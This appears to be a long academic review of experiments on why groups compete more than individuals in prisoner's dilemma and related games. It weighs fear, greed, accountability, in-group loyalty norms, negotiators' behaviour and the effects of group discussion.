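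Since the researchers controlled who would be identifiable, they have good evidence that identifiability reduces competition, but the reason is less clear. Members may have felt ashamed to exploit people who would know what they had done, or worried about retaliation or an awkward meeting afterwards. Schopler and colleagues discuss several possible interpretations. Members may also have trusted the other group more if they assumed that its votes would be public too. In that case, making votes public would reduce fear as well as greed.

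Anonymity can't fully explain the effect. In the Southampton cubicle experiment, each student chose individually and faced a single opponent, so nobody could hide behind a joint decision. Groups still competed much more than individuals when students expected to discuss their choices with their own side. Being answerable to one's own group and being identifiable to the other group can push a member in opposite directions.

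In the 1995 experiment, discussions between groups also contained more statements of distrust, and more statements of greed, than discussions between individuals. Participants made these statements during the interaction, so they are less likely than later ratings of their own motives to be excuses for a choice already made. But with six people talking instead of two, there are more chances for someone to voice a suspicion, so a higher number of distrustful statements doesn't by itself mean that each person was more distrustful.

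### Facing a group and being in one

Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, asked whether people compete because they are playing against a group or because they are in one.

If people compete because they have learned to distrust groups, an individual who faces a group should compete more, and a group that faces an individual should have less to fear. Social support, anonymity and altruistic rationalisation depend on having teammates, so if they drive competition, being in a group should increase it whoever the opponent is.

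Winquist and Larson found evidence that both being in a group and facing one increase competition, with more evidence for being in a group. Taken alone, this would favour the greed explanations. But they also found that distrust mediated both effects, meaning that differences in distrust statistically accounted for at least part of the increase in competition. Being in a group seems to make people more suspicious even when their opponent is an individual. Members might alarm each other by voicing their worries, or they might feel that they shouldn't risk their teammates' money.

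Alternatively, the intention to compete may come before the distrust. People often predict what others will do from what they would do themselves, so those who already intend to compete may expect their opponent to compete too. Being in a group would then increase greed, greed would increase expected competition, and distrust would look like the cause in a mediation analysis.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) reports slightly different results, because its two mixed pairings, a group facing an individual and an individual facing a group, did not differ significantly. Participants always sat in sets of three and believed that they were facing another set of three. The experimenters varied only whether a majority vote bound each set. This design has the advantage of keeping the number of people constant, but three people who sit together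 without having to vote can still encourage each other, so the experiment may understate the effect of having teammates.

Neither result lets us attribute fear solely to the opponent and greed solely to people's own group. Teammates can also make people more fearful, and people can feel less guilty about exploiting an opposing group than one identifiable person.

### When trust makes exploitation attractive

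Trust would stop groups from competing if fear were their only reason to compete. Cohen and Insko use "trust" to mean that a side expects its opponent to cooperate. Their definition does not cover why the side expects this or what it intends to do in response.

Insko, Kirchner and colleagues (2005), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, call the resulting difficulty the "paradox of expected cooperation". A group that expects the other group to cooperate can cooperate in return, but it can also exploit the other group. In the safe-option game, moderate trust can therefore increase competition without increasing cooperation. At *q* = 20%, a purely selfish group earns 48 credits on average by competing, so it prefers to withdraw for 50. If *q* rises to 50%, competing earns 60, so the group competes. A group that refuses to exploit anyone still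 withdraws at 50%, because cooperating would earn it only 40.

In their second experiment, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues varied whether the two sides belonged to the same category. Sharing a category made both groups and individuals more likely to cooperate. It also made groups, but not individuals, more likely to compete. Cooperation and competition can both increase only if people have a third option, such as withdrawing, and choose it less often. Greater trust apparently led groups to give up the safe option, sometimes to cooperate and sometimes to compete.

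This is hard to explain by fear alone, because groups that competed only to protect themselves should have competed less when they saw the other side as one of their own. Instead, competition increased in the second experiment, though the first found only the increase in cooperation. The difference between groups and individuals in the same category was also larger among people prone to guilt. If greed meant indifference to right and wrong, guilt-prone members should have resisted it better. Their behaviour makes more sense if they competed for their teammates, or could tell themselves that they did.

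Other results link trust to cooperation. In a 2001 experiment summarised by Cohen and Insko, researchers told pairs of three-person groups to expect either one round or several, then let all of them play only once. Groups that expected one round put the chance that their opponent would cooperate at 47%, and cooperated 44% of the time themselves. Groups that expected several rounds put the chance at 70% and cooperated 72% of the time.

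These expectations were very accurate, so the groups' distrust can't be explained by prejudice against groups alone. But their accuracy doesn't show why the opponents competed. Some groups may have competed out of greed, and others would then have been right to fear them.

Among groups that expected several rounds, those high in both trust and abstract thinking cooperated 93% of the time. Groups with high trust but little abstract thinking cooperated 74% of the time, and abstract thinkers with low trust only 10%. Cohen and Insko argue that groups need abstract thinking to foresee the consequences of exploiting someone. This might reconcile the two sets of results, since trust would help when a group knows that exploiting the other side will spoil future rounds, but be risky when the group expects to get away with exploitation. However, the researchers measured trust in 2001 rather than assigning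 it, so some of the difference between 93% and 10% may come from cooperative people expecting others to be like them.

### How representatives react to mistakes

Reinders Folmer and colleagues separated the motives in another way, by using accidental errors. In their study, 294 students in Amsterdam played 35 rounds in which each side had ten coins and decided how many to give to the other. A coin was worth 50 cents to its owner and 100 cents to the other side, so both sides earned more if both gave generously, but each could earn more by keeping its own coins. Some students played for themselves. Others believed that a lottery had chosen them to represent a team from their university against a team from another university.

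The other player was actually a computer program that gave six coins in the first round and then copied the student's previous donation. For about half the students, the computer removed three coins from a donation every fourth round, alternating between the student's donation and the program's. Students knew that such errors could happen but received a warning only when one affected their own donation.

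An error in the student's own donation tests greed, because making up for it costs money. An error in the other player's donation tests fear, because the student has to decide whether a small gift was an accident or a betrayal. The table shows the average number of coins students gave in the rounds after each kind of error, compared with the same rounds in games without errors.

| Rounds compared | Individuals, no errors | Individuals, errors | Representatives, no errors | Representatives, errors |
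|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error by the other player | 6.07 | 5.39 | 6.15 | 4.29 |
| After an error in one's own donation | 6.33 | 5.82 | 6.33 | 4.98 |

After the other player's errors, representatives gave 1.86 fewer coins and individuals gave 0.68 fewer, a statistically significant difference of 1.18 coins (p = .017). After errors in their own donations, representatives gave 1.35 fewer coins and individuals gave 0.51 fewer, a difference of 0.84 that was not significant (p = .122). Reinders Folmer and colleagues conclude that the results support fear and not greed.

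The results support fear as a motive, but they are only weak evidence against greed. The two differences, 1.18 and 0.84 coins, are fairly close, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't establish that the effects differ. The design also made greed less likely to show. A representative decides alone, so nobody on the team can encourage a selfish choice or share the blame for it, as Reinders Folmer and colleagues point out. And because the program copied every donation, anyone who tried to exploit it soon received less in return.

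Participants' impressions of the other player are more persuasive evidence. In games without errors, representatives and individuals gave almost the same number of coins after the first round (6.15 and 6.13), so the program must have treated them almost identically. Yet representatives rated the other player as more concerned with maximising its own side's earnings (4.52 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for individuals). They can't have learned this from the program's behaviour. They may partly have made the reasonable assumption that a representative's job is to earn money for a team, but that assumption itself creates distrust between groups.

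Without errors, this suspicion made no visible difference to cooperation over the later rounds, but it mattered when representatives had to interpret a disappointing donation. Distrust may therefore do little harm while the other side's behaviour is clear and reassuring, but a lot of harm when something goes wrong.

### What participants say about their motives

The most direct way to compare fear and greed is to ask people why they competed. Wildschut and Insko did this in the power experiment, immediately after participants made their choice. The table shows the ratings, given on a scale from 1 to 7 and averaged across the five positions.

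| Reason for the choice | Individuals | Groups | Difference | Correlation with competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the other side | 3.45 | 3.87 | 0.42 | .37 |
| Earning more than the other side | 3.78 | 4.72 | 0.93 | .43 |
| Maximising one's own side's earnings | 4.65 | 5.33 | 0.68 | .51 |

All three motives were significantly stronger in groups, but distrust differed least. Whether someone was in a group accounted for about 2% of the variation in distrust, 9% of the variation in the wish to earn more than the other side, and 6% of the variation in the wish to maximise earnings. The questions about distrust were less reliable, but that can't explain this order, which stays the same when a standard correction for unreliability raises the figures to about 3%, 12% and 7%.

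The same correction does make distrust look more important as a reason for competing. Its correlation with competing rises from .37 to about .46, which is almost as high as the correlation for relative gain (.50) and somewhat below that for own earnings (.54). Distrust explains less of the gap between groups and individuals mainly because the two differed less in distrust.

Participants also rated their expectations of the other side before they chose, and these ratings give the fear explanation mixed support. Overall, group members had more negative expectations than individuals (3.56 versus 3.31 on a seven-point scale, p = .003), which Wildschut and Insko take as evidence of greater distrust between groups. But under equal power, where groups and individuals differed most in how much they competed, expectations did not differ significantly, and those of group members were slightly less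 negative (3.27 versus 3.38). After choosing, group members under equal power rated distrust as a somewhat stronger reason for their choice than individuals did (3.64 versus 3.32). These two equal-power differences are small and may be due to chance, but they follow the pattern we would expect if some group members competed for other reasons and afterwards cited distrust because it was a respectable explanation.

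The greed ratings are also hard to interpret, because individuals rated how much they wanted to maximise "my earnings", while group members rated how much they wanted to maximise their *group's* earnings. People find it easier to admit to wanting money for a group than for themselves. Group members' higher ratings might therefore reflect greater greed, a sincere wish to help teammates, or the altruistic rationalisation that the researchers were trying to explain.

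Mediation analyses have the same problems. Winquist and Larson's analysis points to distrust, while Wildschut and Insko's points to relative gain. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a mediation analysis can attribute the effect only to motives it includes, and when motives rise together, the effect of one can be attributed to another. In the power experiment, relative gain was the only motive in the model. An analysis that included distrust and both kinds of greed would be more informative, although it still couldn't establish whether the motive or the decision came first.

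### Where each motive matters

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by choosing games in which only one motive gives a reason to compete.

| Game | Competing protects against a competitor | Competing exploits a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a safe way out | Yes, but withdrawing protects better | Yes |
| Assurance | Yes | No |
| Chicken | No | Yes |

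In an assurance game, each side does best when both cooperate, so it has a reason to compete only if it expects the other side to compete. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula had pairs of three-person groups play a team version of this game. Members talked among themselves, met the other group, talked among themselves again, and then decided individually whether to contribute to their side's effort. All the groups reached the outcome that was best for both sides together. A meeting between groups seems able to produce cooperation when fear is their only reason to compete.

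The payoffs help explain this result. In an assurance game, a group that promises to cooperate has no reason to break its promise if it expects the other side to cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other side has reason to doubt the promise, because the group would earn more by breaking it. Bornstein and Gilula's experiment didn't include a comparison with individuals, so it can't show whether fear makes groups compete more than individuals do, but it suggests that fear is fairly easy to remove when neither group would gain by exploiting the other's cooperation.

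In Chicken, a player who expects the opponent to compete does better by yielding, so there is no defensive reason to compete. Wolf and colleagues still found that groups competed more than individuals in this game, unless mutual competition was very harmful to both sides. Groups also claimed more than individuals as dictators, who have no opponent's choice to fear, and the gap remained when players had a safe way out. Together, these results are strong evidence that groups can compete more than individuals without being more afraid.

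The evidence therefore favors greed over fear in single encounters with known payoffs, if greed includes the wish to come out ahead of the other side. This is clearest when the other side is exposed and can't retaliate. The evidence for fear is strongest when representatives deal with each other repeatedly and have to guess whether a bad result was deliberate. Fear probably matters in single encounters too, but the experiments don't establish how much of the gap between groups and individuals it explains.

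Experiments with reciprocating opponents can't show whether fear or greed matters more. Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006), in *Better to be safe than to be sorry*, argue that cautious reciprocation can make the effect disappear, drawing on Pruitt and Kimmel's theory that people cooperate once they want mutual cooperation and expect the other side to cooperate too. But an opponent that reciprocates is both safer to trust and harder to exploit, so groups should become more cooperative whichever motive had been driving them.

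The evidence for the different sources of greed is also uneven. When researchers manipulated social support and identifiability, groups' choices changed, although each manipulation may have worked in more than one way. Altruistic rationalisation has only indirect support. Sets of three people compete more when they share a common fate, and guilt-prone people do not become less competitive in groups, although one might expect them to. Both findings would also follow if members sincerely believed that they owed it to their group to compete, rather than using the group as an excuse.

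## Does loyalty to one's own group make its members compete?

Cohen, Montoya and Insko (2006), in *Group Morality and Intergroup Relations*, describe the *in-group-favouring norm* as a duty to do what is best for one's own group, however much outsiders suffer. On this view, people follow one moral code as individuals and another as group members. Individuals are expected to be fair, to reciprocate and not to exploit a trusting partner, but a group member who gives up the team's extra credits out of consideration for the other side is behaving badly. Wildschut and colleagues quote a passage of Plato's *Republic* in which Polemarchus defends a similar code, that justice means doing good to friends and evil to enemies.

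Such a norm need not involve hostility. People readily favour their own group but are reluctant to harm others, a pattern that *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* calls well established for both artificial and natural groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, members can't help their own group without hurting the other. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the norm to cause competition mainly where one group's gain is another's loss, or where members think it is. Members who treat a negotiation as a contest may think this even when both groups could gain.

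Norms depend on other people's approval, so members who compete because they feel obliged to should compete more when their own group will find out what they chose. Members who merely use their teammates as a private excuse don't need them to know. Researchers can therefore begin to tell obligation from excuse by varying *accountability to the in-group*, meaning whether members have to answer to their own group for their choices.

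### Choosing in front of one's own group

Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner tested this in a 2002 experiment that Cohen and colleagues summarise. Participants played one round of a prisoner's dilemma as members of a group of five, supposedly against another group of five. Each group's choice was to be decided by majority vote. Some participants expected to discuss their votes with their own group afterwards, while others expected to leave separately. Those who expected a discussion competed significantly more and said they cared more about maximising their group's earnings.

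All of these participants were in groups, so the results don't rule out that an audience makes anyone more competitive. Many people in Western countries regard self-interest as the sensible motive, so an individual who has to explain a choice to strangers might also want to look shrewd. Wildschut and colleagues therefore varied accountability for individuals as well as groups in the Southampton cubicle experiment.

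The researchers told some of the 236 women that they would later meet the two other students on their side of the laboratory to discuss their decisions. They told the rest that they would leave separately and that their decisions would stay anonymous. The two others were teammates who would share their earnings in the group condition, but only fellow participants in the individual condition. After choosing, each student estimated how many of the two had competed and said which choice she thought they had wanted her to make.

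| | Individuals, private | Groups, private | Individuals, accountable | Groups, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed | 17% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Expected share of same-side others competing | 38% | 57% | 41% | 59% |
| Thought same-side others wanted them to compete | 22% | 50% | 14% | 55% |

Accountability nearly doubled competition between groups (p = .011) but did not significantly change competition between individuals. The gap between groups and individuals was 27 percentage points larger under accountability, as the norm predicts, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase is roughly 1 to 53 points. Wildschut and colleagues analysed pairs of opponents, and their tests have the degrees of freedom for 137 pairs, although 236 students make only 118.

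Group members thought their teammates wanted them to compete almost as often in private (50%) as when they were accountable (55%). Accountability apparently did little to create this norm and mostly affected whether members followed it. Among accountable students, those who thought their teammates wanted them to compete were much more likely to do so. In private, this relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. No other measure showed this pattern. Fear, concern with relative gain and the number of teammates a student expected to compete were about as closely related to competing in both conditions.

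Students reported these beliefs only after choosing, so some may have competed first and then assumed that their teammates approved. This could explain why beliefs and choices were correlated, and perhaps why the correlation was stronger under accountability, since a student who expects to defend her choice has more reason to believe that others will like it. Asking about teammates' wishes before the choice would help, though it might also make students think about pleasing them.

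Group members also seem to have misjudged each other. In private, they expected 57% of their teammates to compete, but only 26% did. Nobody asked the teammates what they wanted, but if private choices roughly reflect members' own preferences, many accountable students may have competed to satisfy a demand that few teammates would have made. Individuals also overestimated competition (38% against 17%), so the misjudgment is partly a general tendency to think badly of other people's motives.

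Wildschut and colleagues suggest that sharing earnings may not produce a discontinuity effect unless members are also accountable, because the 9-point gap in the private condition was not significant. But the confidence interval for that gap runs from about −9 to 27 points, which is too wide to establish this. It easily includes the 11-point gap in the power experiment, whose participants never met their fellow members. It is more likely that accountability enlarges the effect than that it creates it.

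The experiment gives less support to the other half of the theory, that fairness governs dealings between individuals. If it does, accountability should have made individuals more cooperative, but it did not. Wildschut and colleagues suggest that accountability may have strengthened both a norm of fairness and a norm of self-interest, which cancelled each other out. A simpler possibility is that cooperation had little room to increase, because only 17% of individuals competed in private. The two people each individual expected to meet also had no stake in the choice.

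### When a guilty conscience favours competing

A member might go along with teammates only to win approval or avoid reproach, without thinking that competing is right. Wildschut and colleagues acknowledge that this would be rational. To find out whether members treat loyalty as a moral duty, researchers have studied people who are prone to guilt, who should try hardest to do what they believe is right. They should cooperate more than others if they think they owe their partner fairness, and compete more if they think they owe their group loyalty.

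The usual measure of guilt proneness is a questionnaire that describes everyday lapses, such as making fun of a friend who isn't there, and asks how likely one would be to react in various ways, such as by apologising. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Ketelaar and Au in which guilt led individuals to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2006 chapter on groups, however, Wildschut and Insko reported that guilt-prone members who expected to discuss their votes with their group competed more than those who voted in private, and were more concerned with out-earning the other side.

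Cohen and colleagues then tried to make students think of loyalty without making anyone accountable. They randomly divided 66 students into groups of three, told them the division reflected their taste in paintings, and seated each student in a separate room. Half spent a few minutes imagining how the other members of their group would feel while voting and on learning the result. The rest were asked to stay objective and not get caught up in their teammates' feelings. Each student then voted for one of four choices, from most cooperative to most competitive. Each step towards competition earned the student's group 15 cents more and cost the other group 35 cents.

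Neither empathy nor guilt proneness made a significant difference on its own, but the two did in combination. Among students who had imagined their teammates' feelings, the more guilt-prone competed more. Among those who had tried to be objective, the more guilt-prone competed slightly less, though this trend could easily be due to chance. Empathy for their teammates made the most guilt-prone students more competitive.

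The experiment was small, and without a neutral condition it can't show whether empathy made guilt-prone students more competitive or staying objective made them more cooperative. Guilt-prone students in the empathy condition also reported more concern for their own group's earnings and less for the two groups' joint earnings, but no more distrust. This pattern fits loyalty better than fear. However, the measure of distrust had a reliability of only 0.39, so it would probably have missed a modest increase.

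Several studies, including the experiment on shared categories described earlier, link guilt proneness to competition between groups. Researchers can't assign people to be guilt-prone, so another trait that goes with guilt, such as conformity, could be responsible. Even so, guilt-prone members in these experiments responded more strongly than others to the conditions that made their group's interests prominent. This is hard to explain if groups simply free people from their consciences, because guilt-prone members should then become more like everyone else.

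### Loyalty and war in preindustrial societies

If loyalty makes people treat outsiders worse, we might expect loyal societies to be peaceful at home and warlike abroad. Cohen and colleagues tested this with a database of 186 mostly preindustrial societies, which ethnographers had usually described between 1850 and 1950. Other researchers had already rated many of these societies on loyalty to the local community or ethnic group, how often they fought, and how they regarded violence. Ratings were often missing, so each analysis covers only about 30 to 80 societies.

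In all four comparisons, the difference between violence towards outsiders and violence towards insiders was larger in societies with higher loyalty. More loyal societies were also more likely to value and enjoy war. In the published counts, 33 of the 50 societies with high loyalty did so (66%), compared with 6 of the 19 with low or moderate loyalty (32%). But loyalty accounted for only 8% of the variation in how societies regarded war.

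The difference between insiders and outsiders widened with loyalty, but the reason depended on the measure. More loyal societies fought outside wars more often, which supports the idea that loyalty goes with aggression. In attitudes to violence, the clearer difference was that loyal societies disapproved more of violence within their own ethnic group. Their approval of violence against outsiders was not significantly higher.

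It is also unclear whether loyalty leads to war, because a society with dangerous neighbours has good reason to value loyalty. Cohen and colleagues find it plausible that loyalty and hostility increase each other. Their data compare more loyal societies with less loyal ones, so they are not direct evidence on whether groups compete more than individuals. They do make it less likely that the connection between loyalty and conflict is peculiar to American and British students playing for small sums.

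### Representatives who expect their side to want toughness

Groups often deal with each other through a representative, whom the rest of the group may later praise, blame or replace. Psychologists studied bargaining through representatives long before anyone proposed the in-group-favouring norm to explain the discontinuity effect. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, trace much of this research to J. Stacy Adams, who argued in 1976 that a negotiator is under pressure from both the people he represents and the people he bargains with.

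Without instructions, representatives tend to assume that their own side wants them to be tough. Gruder found in 1971 that representatives thought their constituents cared much more than they did about winning. Benton and Druckman told some accountable representatives that their group wanted them to cooperate, told others that it wanted them to compete, and gave the rest no instructions. Those without instructions behaved much like those told that their group wanted them to compete. The Southampton students made the same kind of assumption about their teammates. A group that gives no instructions may therefore get a tougher representative than it wants.

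Such toughness can harm the group it is meant to serve. In an experiment by Benton, accountable representatives took longer to finish, made fewer concessions and rejected more offers than unaccountable ones. Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer studied negotiations in which both sides could gain by trading concessions on issues that mattered less to them. Accountable negotiators made more threats, tried harder to dominate and got worse results. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, competing always earns the group more, so the same choice both pleases the group and serves it. In these negotiations, pleasing the group and serving it required different choices, and accountability encouraged representatives to look loyal at their group's expense.

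#### When accountability makes negotiators cooperate

Most of this research studied white, middle-class Americans. Gelfand and Realo suspected that accountability strengthens whatever behaviour people expect their own side to approve of, whether competitive or cooperative. They distinguished individualists, who see themselves mainly as independent of others, from collectivists, who define themselves more by their relationships. If collectivists expect approval for keeping the peace, accountability should make them more cooperative.

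Gelfand and Realo had 102 white and Asian American students negotiate in pairs over the price, colours, billing and circulation of an advertisement. Each student believed they were representing a "manager". Accountable students had to write a page justifying the agreement. The manager would then evaluate them and decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. The other students' agreements were confidential, and they would split their tickets equally with the manager. Gelfand and Realo measured each student's collectivism with a questionnaire instead of inferring it from ethnicity.

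When students were accountable, more collectivist pairs were more willing to concede, described their own behaviour as more cooperative and earned more points. When students were not accountable, all three relationships reversed. Gelfand and Realo interpret the reversal as a release from social expectations that collectivists be accommodating and individualists be tough. In a second study, 109 American and Estonian students read about a similar negotiation and rated how cooperative they expected it to be. Their ratings showed the same pattern.

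The experiment involved only 51 pairs of students, and people who score high on collectivism may differ from others in many ways. The larger problem in applying it to rival groups is that each pair shared a gender and an ethnic background, so collectivists could regard the other negotiator as one of their own. Gelfand and Realo raised the possibility that collectivists would feel obliged to compete against outsiders.

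In *Culture and accountability in negotiation*, Liu, Friedman and Hong ran two studies with Chinese and American participants and found Gelfand and Realo's predicted effect only when the other negotiator was a member of the in-group. We therefore can't expect accountability to make collectivists more cooperative towards a rival group. More generally, accountability seems to make representatives do what they think their own side wants, whether that is to cooperate or to compete. In *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation*, Gelfand, Brett and colleagues extend this reasoning to teams, suggesting that a team may amplify whichever norms are prominent in its culture.

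### Watched by one side, hidden from the other

In the Southampton experiment, members competed more when they expected their teammates to learn what they had chosen. In the identifiability experiment, members competed less when they expected the other group to learn how they had voted. These findings are compatible because the other group wants a member to cooperate, while her own group may think her weak or disloyal if she does. Together, the two findings lead to the following predictions.

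| | Own group won't learn the member's choice | Own group will learn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Other side won't learn who competed** | Little pressure from either audience | Strongest pressure to compete |
| **Other side will learn who competed** | Strongest pressure to cooperate | Pressures conflict |

The table is a prediction, because neither experiment varied both audiences. The Southampton experiment hints at what happens when the pressures conflict, because its students could not hide behind a joint decision. Accountability to their own side still made group members more likely to compete. The prospect of a discussion with two teammates apparently influenced them more than the opponent, with whom they had talked for only one minute.

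Transparency within a group and transparency towards the other side can have different effects. A secret ballot protects members who want to cooperate from their teammates' disapproval, and members who want to compete from the other side's. Publishing every vote removes both protections. The net effect of either rule depends on whose opinion members care about more, which probably varies with how long they expect to deal with each group.

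### A leader who answers to nobody

If accountability pushes representatives to compete, a leader who doesn't have to answer to the group might behave more like an individual. Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, with two experiments that compared interactions between group leaders with interactions between individuals. In the first, leaders who were accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. One person decided for each side, so this difference did not require a joint decision by several people.

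In Pinter and colleagues' second experiment, leaders who were highly prone to guilt competed less when they were unaccountable than when they were accountable, and the unaccountable ones did not differ significantly from individuals. Pinter and colleagues argue that a leader without a group to answer to feels normative pressure to cooperate, and that a guilt-prone leader is motivated to respond to it. Proneness to guilt, which makes members compete in front of their own group, seems to make leaders cooperate when the group isn't watching.

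Freedom from accountability therefore removes one reason for a leader to compete, but it does not ensure cooperation, because more then depends on the leader's own conscience. Pinter and colleagues claim to have eliminated the discontinuity effect only for leaders high in guilt proneness. An unaccountable leader with little sense of guilt has no group to please, but may still see nothing wrong with exploiting the other side. Even for guilt-prone leaders, a non-significant difference from individuals does not rule out a small one.

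Other reasons to compete would also remain. Opponents may distrust a leader because he acts for a group, whether or not he answers to it. In the Amsterdam experiment with accidental errors, students who acted for a team gave less than individuals did after a disappointing donation, so acting for others may also make people more suspicious. Accountability may even make some leaders compete less. Gelfand and Realo's more collectivist negotiators were less cooperative when nobody would evaluate them, at least towards people of their own background.

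The evidence on unaccountable leaders comes from laboratory games, in which a leader has no office to lose and no rivals within the group. The leaders' guilt proneness also reflected whatever variation existed among the participants. Outside the laboratory, people who answer to nobody have usually competed for their position, and they may be less prone to guilt than the leaders for whom the effect disappeared.

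## How does discussion change what a group chooses?

A leader can decide alone, but in most of these experiments group members talk before settling on one choice. They often disagree at first, so the group's choice depends on who gives way.

### When one member disagrees with the other two

Morgan and Tindale (2002), in *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, studied a situation in which competing meant breaking an agreement. Two sides, each a three-person group or an individual, first negotiated a deal in a task that allowed both to gain. Each side then chose whether to keep the deal or break it, with payoffs that formed a prisoner's dilemma. Groups earned more points than individuals in the negotiation, so they were able to find deals that suited both sides. They were still more likely to break the deal afterwards, even when the negotiation had been cooperative.

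Groups with two members who favoured competing competed in 91% of cases, but groups with two members who favoured cooperating cooperated in only 48%. A lone member who wanted to compete therefore prevailed 52% of the time, compared with 9% for a lone member who wanted to cooperate. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, a review of experiments on groups in games, also mention that one competitor was enough to make the whole group compete in more than half of cases.

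Suppose that each member of a three-person group favours competing with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and that unanimous groups do what their members want.

| Members who favour competing | How often this happens | How often the group then competes | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 100% | 0.064 |
| Two | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288 | 91% | 0.262 |
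| One | 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.432 | 52% | 0.225 |
| None | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.551, so the group competes about 55% of the time. If the majority always got its way, the group would compete only when two or three members favoured it, which happens about 35% of the time (0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352). The difference comes from groups with a single competitor, the most common kind.

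An individual with the same preferences would compete 40% of the time. Groups that settle their disagreements this way would therefore compete 15 percentage points more often than individuals, even if everyone began the discussion with the preferences they would have had alone.

Majority voting makes mostly cooperative groups even more cooperative. The same calculation for other starting points shows that the pattern in Morgan and Tindale's groups works differently.

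| Chance that each member favours competing | Group competes under majority rule | Group competes with Morgan and Tindale's percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% | 55% |
| 60% | 65% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 91% |

With these percentages, a group always competes more often than its members would alone. The relative increase is largest when few people want to compete, because a group of three has three chances of including someone who does.

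The calculation probably overstates the effect in real groups. Members who have just negotiated together are likely to have similar views, and the more often they agree, the less it matters who wins arguments. If all groups were unanimous, they would compete 40% of the time, as individuals do. The percentages also come from a single experiment, in which a member who wanted to break a deal may have felt more strongly than teammates who were content to keep it. A lone competitor might win less often when nobody feels strongly.

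Within a group, a lone competitor can appeal to the norm of putting one's own group first, while a lone cooperator has to ask teammates to give up money for outsiders. The competitor's teammates might give in without being convinced, but an ultimatum-game experiment by Robert and Carnevale suggests that discussion can change people's minds. As Kugler and colleagues describe it, groups made lower offers than individuals, and each group's most competitive members had the most influence on its offer. When members later made offers alone, their offers remained low. The members may have become more selfish, or they may have learned from their teammates that the other side would accept less.

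### Do groups understand the game better?

Jacob Rabbie, Hein Lodewijkx and their colleagues at Utrecht proposed an alternative to the view that groups are greedier and more fearful. They think group members are more rational and more focused on results, partly because discussion helps them understand the game. Someone who decides alone may miss that competing pays more in a single round, but in a group, one member who notices this can explain it to the others.

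Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to recognise, so a group can usually solve them if any member can. Working out whether competing gives a higher payoff in a given matrix is one such problem. Kugler and colleagues add that members can catch each other's mistakes, and they think groups probably understand the rules of these games better than individuals do.

Gong and colleagues looked for this process in recordings of their groups' discussions and called it "smart-strategy persuasion". When payoffs were certain, 13 of the 14 groups they recorded accepted every suggestion to compete for higher profits. One participant described her group's method as "One proposed and explained. We all nodded." In half the groups, at least one member realised that competing was the best choice according to game theory.

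As an illustration, Gong and colleagues suppose that each person has a 1/2 chance of working out that competing pays more. The chance that at least one of three people does so is then 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Their recordings suggest the true chance is lower. If half of all three-person groups contain someone who works it out, each person's chance is only about 21%. Better understanding could then make groups compete at most 29 percentage points more than individuals, and less if some people compete without having worked this out.

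For groups of three, this advantage is at most about 38 points, when each person has a 42% chance of finding the answer. Gong and colleagues found a gap of 48 points, so pooling insight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, though, because a small early difference can grow in repeated play as each side responds to the other's choices. Some members may also have understood the game without saying so on the recording.

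Economists have mostly favoured this kind of explanation. Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing this way lowers the two sides' joint earnings. If the chance of competing rises from 40% to 55%, as in the example above, average joint earnings in the matrix with payoffs of 80, 60, 40 and 20 fall from 104 credits to 98.

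This conclusion combines two separate claims, that a group may be better at seeing which choice pays more and that it may care more about making that choice. People who understand the matrix perfectly can still cooperate because they think exploiting a partner is wrong. Better understanding leads to more competition only if members are willing to act on it, so the Utrecht account also depends on some greed.

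### How well does the rational account fit the evidence?

In 2007, Wildschut and Insko reviewed the evidence for both accounts and concluded that explanations based on fear and greed generally fit the results better than explanations in which discussion improves understanding. They thought a complete explanation was still missing. Both belong to the research programme that developed the fear and greed explanations, so they were judging their own theory. Their rivals, Lodewijkx and colleagues, were no more neutral, since they based their case partly on their own earlier studies at Utrecht.

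Several experiments, including some by other researchers, support the reviewers' conclusion. The simplest evidence is that the effect can appear without any discussion inside the group, as it did in the Southampton cubicle experiment when students expected to explain their choices afterwards. This happened even though the experimenter had checked that each student understood the matrix. Expecting to explain a choice did not make individuals more competitive, although it might make people study the payoffs more carefully.

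Kugler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Garza, Becker and Kugler that compared the prisoner's dilemma with Chicken and Stag Hunt, a form of the assurance game. Groups competed more than individuals in all three games, most of all in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stag Hunt result is hard to reconcile with the rational account. A group that understands this game will compete only if it doubts that the other side will cooperate, so fear seems to play some part.

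The uncertain version of Gong and colleagues' game gives the rational account more support, but only for groups. When losses were a matter of chance, only 17% of the recorded groups had a member who worked out that competing was better on average. Eleven of the 30 groups rejected at least one suggestion to compete, most often because it seemed too risky. Groups cooperated more in this version, as expected if competing was harder to argue for. But individuals cooperated much less, even though uncertainty should have made the advantage of competing harder for them to see too, so attitudes to risk must have mattered as well as understanding.

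In Morgan and Tindale's experiment, a lone member who favored competing persuaded the rest of the group only about half the time. If the others had only needed someone to point out which choice had the higher payoff, that member should have succeeded nearly every time. But this is weak evidence against the rational account, because a member can want to compete without being able to explain why competing has the higher payoff.

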